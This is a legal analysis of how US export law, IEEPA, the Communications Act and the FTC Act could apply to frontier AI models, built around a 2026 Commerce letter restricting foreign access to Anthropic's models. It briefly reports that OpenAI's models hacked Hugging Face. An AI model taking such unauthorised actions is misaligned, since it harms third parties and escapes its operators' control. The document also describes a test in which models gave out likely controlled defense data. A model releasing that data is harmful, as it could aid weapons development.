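Export controls fit model weights most easily. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of a model from its weights, and BIS had already treated weights as controllable in the Diffusion Rule. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving a foreign national access to weights is probably a release of technology. The main textual difficulty is that information counts as technology only if it is necessary for some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified which items the two models were necessary for.

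A control on weights would not have affected the public, because the weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control when a customer uses Claude. The customer sends a prompt through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model, and receives text. The only foreign persons the control would affect are employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein thought that barring them could be counterproductive in the short run, since some might be the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and that over time it would drive away the foreign talent American laboratories depend on.

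#### The answers

A model's answers can contain controlled information whether or not the model itself is controlled. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel in Just Security, makes the fullest case for this view. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define technology by what the information is for, so it makes no difference whether an engineer wrote it or a model generated it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defense articles, work similarly.

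The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, working with an expert who had previously classified defense items for the State Department. The testers used plain questions and no tricks, and every model produced information likely to count as ITAR-controlled technical data in at least one category of defense articles. They did not build anything to check that the answers were accurate, so the test does not show how useful the information would be.

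Treating a model's answer as the export avoids the question of whether anything was released, because the answer plainly reaches the user who asked for it. Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is the developer that runs the model and grants access, since it has the authority to determine and control what it sends out. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

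Khawam and Schnabel argue that the exclusions for published and public domain information often would not cover a model's output, even though models learn largely from public text. They give three reasons. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in no source. Some training data may not meet the regulatory tests for the exclusions. And an answer written for one user is a private communication, even if anyone may ask for one.

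Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient. In one example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no license, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited entirely. A model has no reliable way to identify which of the three is using it. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cites the two writers who gave this example as raising doubts that the export rules were meant to reach models at all. They have no doubt that the rules apply to a model's answers, but they object that the rules work badly there and that the agencies have given no guidance.

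The output reading is not an adequate defense of the June letter. Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the two models by name and did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items those answers would help someone develop. The government could argue that it had to bar all access to stop some answers. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic justification and thinks it depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which is the fact in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that users have at most potential access to answers nobody has yet requested, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

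#### Any use at all

The main obstacle to treating every use of a model as an export is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2016. BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release either, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

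BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing, in which customers use software or processors on someone else's machines. Companies have relied on three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remained on its website when Lutnick wrote. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Running a model for a customer is hard to distinguish from providing computing capacity.

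Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation. A competitor can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so repeated access may transfer much of what the weights contain. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but expressly excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a release.

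The analogy to object code is a good one, but it concerns only deemed exports inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation might also justify a narrower control, such as one on accounts that send suspicious volumes of queries, but it gives little support to a rule that stops a Canadian programmer from asking a single question.

The "published" exception seems to give Anthropic another defense, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls plausible because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. The exception parallels an exemption for informational materials in the emergency powers statute. This defense seems weaker than the argument about release, and the two are hard to combine. If Anthropic's users never receive the model, then Anthropic has not distributed it to the public, and users cannot pass it on. The exception is a much better fit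 for a developer that posts its weights online.

The letter's wording leaves its scope somewhat unclear. According to the essay, Lutnick targeted "sending or taking" the models abroad and "release of the model" to foreign nationals. If "release" has the meaning BIS gave it in 2016, the letter never covered ordinary conversations with Fable, and Anthropic could have kept the service running. Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating API access as a release. Anthropic, which had 90 minutes and faced a threat of criminal penalties, understandably read it the same way.

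### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It sued on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., after its software developers in Canada lost access to Fable. It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order against enforcement, as CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost in a fast-moving market. Its complaint alleged that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

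Legion voluntarily dropped the case within days of the controls ending, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, July 7, 2026). No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so the government has no precedent for or against its position, but the threat of controls can still be useful to it. Later that month, according to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that decline to show them to the government voluntarily.

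### A bill to cover remote access

Five months before the letter, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, which would amend ECRA "to provide for control of remote access of items". Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives the vote as 369 to 22 and explains that the bill would let BIS require licenses and impose penalties for remote access, as it does for exports. The official summary, reproduced on Congress Docket, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under American jurisdiction through a network connection, from a place other than the item's physical location. BIS could also define other forms of access by regulation. These controls would apply where use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote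 Access Security Act* (2026).

The bill's sponsors spoke mostly about Chinese companies renting AI chips, but its definition also appears to cover a foreign user who sends prompts to a model on an American server. The bill would therefore settle most of the dispute over whether such access counts as a "release". BIS would still have to show that the model is a controlled item, and the control list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026. BIS might be able to fill that gap with an "is informed" letter. The law would still not cover use by Americans.

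The bill also bears on what ECRA means now. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and Sen. McCormick's office said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs more authority. Courts usually give little weight to what a later Congress thinks an earlier one enacted, especially when the bill has not become law, and lawmakers sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that already exists. BIS's own conduct is more damaging to a claim that it already has the power. WilmerHale reports that the bureau lobbied for the bill, apparently on the premise that it lacked that power, and government lawyers would have to explain why.

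After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins (2026) noted. By mid-November it had not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### What BIS has done since

BIS does not appear to have issued any rule on access to models since the letter, but it has issued one on access to chips. "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the threshold.

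The rule takes models into account in one respect. According to Holland & Knight, BIS has explained that an exporter must also consider whether a data center's customer is training models for a company in one of those countries or providing models to it. The duty still applies to the chips. National Law Review notes that the text of the rule does not cover computing power rented from a data center inside the United States, so a developer that serves its model from American servers would seem to fall outside it.

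WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule, because parts of it seem to regulate the service of providing computing power. The chip rule still has a stronger legal basis than the Anthropic letter, because a chip that leaves the country is undoubtedly an export to which BIS can attach conditions, whereas access to a model on an American server is not clearly an export.

To control models openly, BIS could publish technical thresholds under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category, which Mayer Brown suggests would show all developers which capabilities concern the government. BIS would then have to choose between two approaches that Hoefer distinguishes: controlling only capabilities that no other available model offers, or controlling any sensitive capability, however common. The Diffusion Rule leaned toward the first, since it did not control closed models weaker than published ones.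 Lutnick's letter looks like the second, if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same. The second approach is much easier to administer and would cover far more models.

### The sample duty under export law

Export law has better tools for the sample duty, which concerns biological weapons, than the ones Commerce used in June. According to Just Security's analysis of the Anthropic directive, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A failed biological weapons test fits that power more closely than a cybersecurity flaw fit the military intelligence power used in June. The EAR also bars American persons, including companies, from supporting the development of such weapons even when no item subject to the regulations is involved, as CSET explains. A control on support might therefore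 apply whether or not access to a model is an export.

Another obstacle is that these prohibitions generally depend on what the developer knows. A developer whose model fails the test knows that the model could help somebody make a weapon, which is different from knowing that a particular customer is making one. Commerce can use an "is informed" letter to give notice about named users or countries, but a letter covering every foreign user would face the same objection as the June letter.

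Export law can thus support the hold better than the rest of the duty, but only in part. BIS could probably require a license before a developer sends a model's weights abroad or gives foreign employees access to them. Its power to stop foreign customers from using a model on American servers is doubtful, and a release confined to Americans involves no export. In June the letter held back the whole release only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans.

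BIS could bring in testing and reporting only indirectly, by asking for test results before it grants a license or lifts a control. This is roughly how Anthropic came to make its commitments on protocols and releases. The provisions Lutnick cited do not let BIS order a test from a developer that exports nothing. Export rules can also hinder testing. A tester has to draw out dangerous answers, and if a foreign colleague sees answers that contain controlled technology, the laboratory may have made a deemed export without a license. Khawam and Schnabel recommend access controls and logging to manage this risk. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

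The largest gap is for developers that publish their weights. Foreign users can then download the model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, so this is the kind of release a government worried about biological weapons would most want to hold back. But the EAR does not cover published information, and BIS exempted published weights even from the one control it wrote for models.

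## Emergency economic powers and foreign transactions

Under export law, the government's power over a foreign customer who uses a model on an American server depends on whether that use is an export. That question matters much less under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA, 1977), which covers dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, even if nothing leaves the country. Presidents use IEEPA mainly for economic sanctions. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Commerce Department relied on export law, not IEEPA, in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but the Biden administration had already based one AI proposal on IEEPA.

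### What the act requires and allows

The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". He may use the powers only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. He must also immediately send Congress a report that explains the threat and names the countries concerned, and then report at least every six months.

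A President has limited power to extend an old emergency to a new threat. President Obama's 2015 declaration concerned malicious cyber activity from abroad, so it would not support requiring a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. President Clinton's 1994 declaration on the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which his successors have kept renewing, is a closer match. Even that would justify measures only against the foreign part of the danger.

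The act's main grant of power also covers only property in which any foreign country "or a national thereof has any interest", and it applies to people and property under American jurisdiction. The President may investigate, regulate, prevent or prohibit dealings in such property, including buying, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. The President may also nullify or void these dealings, block them during an investigation, or "direct and compel" them. A foreign national's interest counts regardless of where that person lives, so a Canadian customer living in Ohio would qualify.

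Other clauses cover foreign exchange, certain bank transfers, and the import or export of currency and securities. Another lets the President confiscate foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack.

The verbs are broad, but courts read them with limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six Supreme Court justices held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* explains.

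IEEPA also lets the President require any person to keep records and supply "complete information" under oath about a covered transaction, before, during or after it. This power is in one respect easier to use than section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because the government does not have to connect its questions to defense production. The penalties are also much heavier than the $10,000 fine under that act. IEEPA allows a civil penalty of up to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

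### The exemption for information

IEEPA gives the President no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment after Representative Howard Berman, in 1988, with a list of examples such as publications, films, photographs and tapes. In 1994 Congress broadened it to cover "any information", in any format and by any means of transmission, and added CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds to the list.

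The exemption does not protect material "otherwise controlled for export" under section 5 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, or under section 6 to the extent that the controls serve nonproliferation or antiterrorism policies. The Export Control Reform Act replaced most of the 1979 act in 2018, so how this limit applies to newer controls is somewhat uncertain. The exemption also does not protect material covered by the espionage laws.

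Litigation over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, suggests how courts might apply the exemption to a digital service. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to order restrictions on the app. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions, not speech. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions in preliminary rulings, reasoning that they would indirectly regulate the videos and other material users exchanged. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the point.

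IEEPA separately exempts personal communications that involve no "transfer of anything of value". This exemption is unlikely to help a developer that charges for its model, and a conversation with a machine probably does not count as a personal communication.

### A weights file, a subscription and an answer

Suppose an American developer sells a copy of its model's weights to a company in Brazil. The buyer acquires an interest in the file, so the act applies unless the file is exempt. The Institute for Law & AI considers it legally uncertain whether the exemption covers weights. A file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and the exemption applies regardless of format. But the statute's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, while weights make a computer do something. In discussing free speech, the institute similarly notes that humans cannot read weights.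 The developer probably has the better textual argument, but a judge might hesitate to extend a protection for books and films to a file that could help someone build a weapon.

The exception for export-controlled material gives the government limited help. The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS could still use a letter to require a license for a particular model because of its possible use in weapons, and the exception might then apply. But BIS would then have little need for IEEPA, because export law would already require a license.

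Published weights are even harder to control. The export regulations do not apply to them, so the exception probably does not either. It is also unclear which foreigner has an interest in the weights before anyone abroad downloads them.

The government's case for regulating foreign access to AI models under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is strongest for paid subscriptions. When a customer in Brazil pays an American company for continuing access, that is a transaction under any reading, whether or not the model has been "released". The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most sanctions under IEEPA, already restricts some "cloud-based services" to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could require American laboratories to undergo safety evaluations before they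 sell subscriptions abroad.

The developer would answer that customers pay for text, and that a ban on the subscription indirectly bans the text. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June 2026 letter, argued in its complaint that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. The TikTok rulings support this kind of argument. But TikTok carried material that its users had made, while a developer sells new text that its model generates for each customer. That looks more like a service, and a court might well treat it as one.

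A single answer from a model most resembles exempt information because it is usually plain text. But the Harvard Law Review essay describes the exemption in OFAC's sanctions rules as covering "preexisting" materials, and an answer does not exist until the user asks for it. If the statute does contain that limit, an answer may have less protection than a finished weights file. However, the limit is OFAC's interpretation, and the statute's words "any information" do not obviously imply it.

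An answer with controlled instructions for growing a pathogen could also fall outside the exemption, under its exception for nonproliferation controls. The government could then prohibit the answers it most fears, but it would have to identify them among a very large number of harmless ones. A rule that blocked all answers to foreigners would depend on the weaker argument that none of the answers are information.

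### The cloud proposal of January 2024

Commerce avoided most of these problems in its one attempt to use IEEPA for AI, because its proposal regulated the rental of computers, not models or their answers. The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent processing power and storage from a cloud provider. It began with an order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to others before investigators could identify them, so the order directed Commerce to make providers verify their foreign customers' identities.

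Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report large training runs. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented the order as a further response to the cyber emergency declared in 2015. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed one rule combining this duty with the earlier one.

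A provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, check the customer's identity, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers do the same. The rule would not have applied to an account if the provider had verified that the customer and the customer's owners were all American.

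The proposed rule would also have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction that it knew could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. According to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the report would have had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also have had to describe how the weights would be protected and disclose any unauthorized access to weights or source code in the previous four years. Commerce left the technical definition of a covered model to later rules.

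The proposal is a weak precedent for the sample duty. It would have required reports from providers rather than developers, and it would not have required any testing. The trigger was a model's potential for cyberattacks, not biological weapons. An American developer would have had to report only if it also acted as a provider, for instance by agreeing to train a covered model for a foreign company.

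The proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce bar or restrict accounts for foreign persons who used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or for customers in countries with many such users. But providers would have had 180 days to comply with a decision, which is far too slow for holding back a model that has just failed a test.

The objections were mostly practical. In an earlier round of comments in 2021, some respondents told Commerce that skilled hackers would evade identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this use of IEEPA was considerably less controversial than using the Defense Production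 Act to require reports from developers. One likely reason is that IEEPA's wording fits a foreign company renting American computers well.

Commerce stopped taking comments on April 29, 2024, and the proposal apparently went no further. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still lists its status as "processing consultation". Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports. A March 2025 presidential notice continuing the cyber emergency mentioned that revocation but did not mention any revocation of the 2021 order. The 2021 order therefore still authorized the identity checks at that point, and Commerce could have finished that half of the rule.

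BIS has since used export law instead. Its November 2026 chip rule has a know-your-customer element, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from China or other listed countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign. The 2024 proposal would also have covered Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States, but the chip rule appears not to.

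### An order written for imports

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, also rests on IEEPA. It declared an emergency over the ability of foreign adversaries to exploit weaknesses in information and communications technology and services used in the United States. Commerce can block transactions in such technology if a company under a foreign adversary's control or direction designed, made or supplied it. Defense Daily's *Commerce Department Will Create Interim, Final Regulations For ICT Import Ban* called the order an import ban. In early 2024, Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* described the Commerce office that administers the order as nascent, with relatively little enforcement until then.

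The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the order would have been an even worse fit for the restrictions on Fable and Mythos than export law. The emergency concerns what adversaries might do through technology that Americans buy from them, but Anthropic is an American company, and the government's complaint was that foreigners might obtain its model. The order also directs officials to decide which countries or persons are adversaries, but the June letter covered every foreign national.

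The order would be a better basis for a duty on a Chinese developer that sells its model to Americans. Commerce could make such sales conditional on a safety test, much as the Institute for Law & AI suggests for foreign companies under IEEPA generally. The developer could still invoke the Berman Amendment, which protects imports of information as well as exports. The order is unlikely to support a duty on an American developer unless the developer builds its product with an adversary's technology.

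### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President an emergency power that does not depend on any foreign interest. Once he has proclaimed a war or national emergency, he may close, or let the government use or control, any radio station or any "device capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz that is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could arguably include most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but it reports that no President has used section 606(c) and doubts that courts would accept it as the basis for an AI oversight program. Congress apparently wanted to stop enemy aircraft from navigating by American radio signals, and a server is hard to describe as a navigational aid. Even on the broadest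 reading, the President could shut down a developer's machines but would have no clear power to make the developer test a model or report the result.

### The sample duty and the domestic developer

For a developer with foreign customers, IEEPA could support nearly all of the sample duty. The President could prohibit sales of a new model to foreigners without a license, and grant the license only after the developer had tested the model for help with biological weapons and reported the result. If the model failed, the developer could not sell it to foreigners. It could still release the model to Americans the same day, unless it was unable to distinguish foreign users from American ones, as Anthropic was in June 2026.

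If the developer has only American customers, owners and business partners, the President has nothing to regulate under the statute, because no foreign country or national has an interest in the weights. The reporting power covers the same transactions and property, along with whatever else is necessary to enforce the controls on them, so it does not apply either. If the people likely to misuse the model are also in the United States, the President would have trouble showing the foreign threat that the statute requires.

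The government might reply that foreign spies or terrorists could steal the model or use it through an American accomplice. That may show a foreign threat, but the act also requires a foreign interest in the property, and hoping to steal the weights does not give anyone an interest in them. The government would have a somewhat better argument if the company had foreign shareholders, since the statute covers "any interest". But a shareholder ordinarily owns part of the company rather than its property, and if a few foreign shares were enough, a President could use an emergency to direct almost any company listed on an American stock exchange. The government would have a much stronger case if a foreign partner had a license to the weights or a foreign lender had a claim on them.

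## Unfair and deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The FTC can enforce it without an emergency, an export or a federal contract, so it applies even to a developer whose customers, owners and partners are all American, which export law and emergency powers largely don't reach. Section 5 covers almost every for-profit company, with exceptions that include banks and common carriers. It generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, so a university could probably train a model and post its weights without being subject to FTC enforcement.

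Congress did not list the practices that section 5 forbids. The FTC brings cases against companies before its own administrative judge or in federal court, and usually settles for an order that lasts 20 years. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that the agency may not sue directly in federal court for restitution to deceived consumers (Merrill, *Antitrust Rulemaking*, 2023). But a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, so most of the agency's leverage comes from its orders.

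### When a practice is unfair

For most of the act's history, Congress left "unfair" undefined, and the FTC read it broadly. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board said the plan would make it a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The FTC then adopted a narrower definition, and Congress put a version of it into the act in 1994 as section 5(n). The agency may call a practice unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

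- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may cite established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding. It therefore could not win a case by arguing only that frontier models threaten national security.

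### How lawsuits created a duty to secure data

The argument that section 5 could support AI safety duties rests mostly on the FTC's data security cases. No general federal statute required companies to protect customer data, but in the early 2000s the agency sued companies that had broken promises in their privacy policies. In 2005 it went further and accused BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer, of unfairness simply for protecting card data badly. Dozens of companies settled similar cases, and lawyers came to treat the published complaints and settlements as a guide to what "reasonable" security required.

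Few companies have challenged the FTC in court, so there are few rulings. The hotel company Wyndham did so after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers obtained card data on more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that section 5 did not cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected.

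In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could violate the statute, not notice of the FTC's detailed views. Section 5(n) sets out a cost-benefit test, and the court reasoned that after hackers had broken in twice, Wyndham could see that its security might fail that test. The ruling came before trial and only let the case go forward. Wyndham settled later that year.

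In 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, to set up a reasonable data-security program. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with data on about 9,300 patients, though the FTC had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. The court assumed for argument's sake that LabMD's conduct was unfair, but found that the order named no specific act to stop and set a standard too vague for a court to enforce.

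The FTC's later orders have been more detailed. They commonly require safeguards such as encryption and access controls, yearly certification by a senior executive, and regular reviews by an outside assessor. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the agency could try to reach similar settlements with AI laboratories and so build something like a licensing regime one company at a time. The institute regards this approach as a stopgap. The approach also depends on courts accepting that releasing an AI system without good safety practices is unfair or deceptive.

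### Releasing an untested model

Suppose the developer in the sample duty releases its model without testing whether it helps with biological weapons, and the FTC claims that the release was unfair. Deaths from an attack would be a substantial injury, but the victims may never have used the model, and section 5(n) requires injury to "consumers".

The most useful precedent is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran a website that let users create checks without properly verifying that the bank account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. The Ninth Circuit held Neovi liable although the victims had never dealt with its website, so an injured consumer does not have to be the company's customer. But Neovi's victims were at least bank customers who lost money. If "consumers" included everyone, almost any dangerous act by a business would be an unfair practice, and a court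 might refuse to make the FTC a general safety agency.

The FTC would have more trouble showing that injury is likely. A developer that ran no tests does not know how dangerous its model is, and the agency probably does not know either. In LabMD, the FTC argued that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even when its probability is low. That reading would fit a biological attack well. But in a preliminary ruling in 2016, the Eleventh Circuit said it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. If other courts agreed, the FTC would need evidence about the particular model, perhaps from outsiders who tested it after release.

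The attacker's crime alone would probably not excuse the developer. In *Wyndham*, where hackers committed the crimes, the Third Circuit said that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if its conduct was not the most direct cause. Neovi could not escape liability by blaming the fraudsters either, but it had received many complaints about them, while a developer releasing a new model may have had no such warning. A developer that had run the test, seen the model fail and released it anyway would be in a much worse position.

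Bystanders cannot avoid an attack, so the second condition is easy to meet. The third depends on what the FTC objects to. If it objects to the developer's failure to test the model, it must weigh the risk against the cost of testing, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If it objects to the release itself, it must weigh the risk against all the model's benefits to users, and the developer could also argue that rival models already provide the same dangerous help.

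Section 5 has come closest to imposing a duty to test AI in the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to spot shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy and had wrongly flagged customers. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Palindrome Technologies' *Truth, Lies, and Algorithms* calls the case a crucial precedent for treating a failure to test as unfair, but a settlement does not bind courts. Rite Aid was also a deployer of AI, not a developer, and the people it harmed were customers in its own stores.

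A developer would also object that no agency has said which biological tests are enough. The FTC could reply, as it did to Wyndham, that industry practice gives notice, since the leading developers already run such tests. That argument would be fair against a large company but weaker against a newcomer. An order to release only "reasonably safe" models would repeat the mistake in the FTC's order against LabMD, which was too vague to enforce. An order to run a named set of tests before each release and give the results to an outside assessor would be much easier to enforce.

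The Institute for Law & AI cites commentators who consider the ban on unfair practices an "awkward tool" for risks the FTC has not traditionally handled, such as weapons development. The agency appears to have few experts on pathogens and would have to borrow them, most likely from the government's AI testing center.

Under section 13(b) of the act, the FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction to block a release when it has reason to believe that the company is violating the law or is about to. To do this for a model that had failed its test, the FTC would have to learn of the result before the release, and section 5 does not require the developer to report it.

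### The Rytr reversal and misuse by customers

The FTC can also accuse a company of giving others the means to deceive the public, a theory called means-and-instrumentalities liability. In September 2024, as part of an enforcement sweep called Operation AI Comply, the agency used both this theory and unfairness against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service for writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented.

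Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 it set the Rytr order aside, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

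- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate section 5.

The FTC found none of these in Rytr's case. The tool had legitimate uses, and the complaint did not allege that any customer had published a false review. The agency reasoned that the complaint's logic would also make the makers of pencils and printers liable. It rejected the unfairness claim as well, because the complaint had not shown likely injury or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The law firm Parker Poe, in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), reads the decision as an attempt to rule out cases that rely mainly on speculative misuse by others.

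Means-and-instrumentalities liability was never a good basis for the sample duty. It requires the customer to deceive or mistreat consumers in commerce, and someone who releases a pathogen does neither in the usual sense. The decision's discussion of unfairness matters more. A developer would certainly cite it in its defense, although a failed biological weapons test is far stronger evidence of likely injury than anything in the Rytr complaint. A later Commission could return to the broader view because the order is not a court ruling.

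Ferguson's emphasis has since changed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and other developers then reported incidents of their own. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* traces Ferguson's views from the Rytr dissent to a Reuters event on September 25, where he said it was not the time for new laws but insisted that existing ones apply to AI agents. He objected to describing agents as if they were people because he thought this shielded the companies responsible, and said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

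Rytr's customers might have misused its tool, whereas OpenAI's models did the hacking without an outside criminal telling them to. Ferguson can therefore hold a developer responsible for what its own agents do and still doubt that it should answer for a customer's crime, which is what the sample duty concerns.

### Deception and published safety promises

Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was hurt.

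Most of the agency's AI cases have been of this kind. The FTC's (2025) list of its AI work includes DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and Evolv, whose scanners were supposed to find weapons in schools. According to the blog Shadow AI Watch's *FTC AI Enforcement Playbook*, DoNotPay had not properly trained or tested its product, and Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons reliably. Both companies settled. The present Commission has continued to bring such cases. Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as shifting from theories that treat AI tools themselves as the problem toward concrete false statements.

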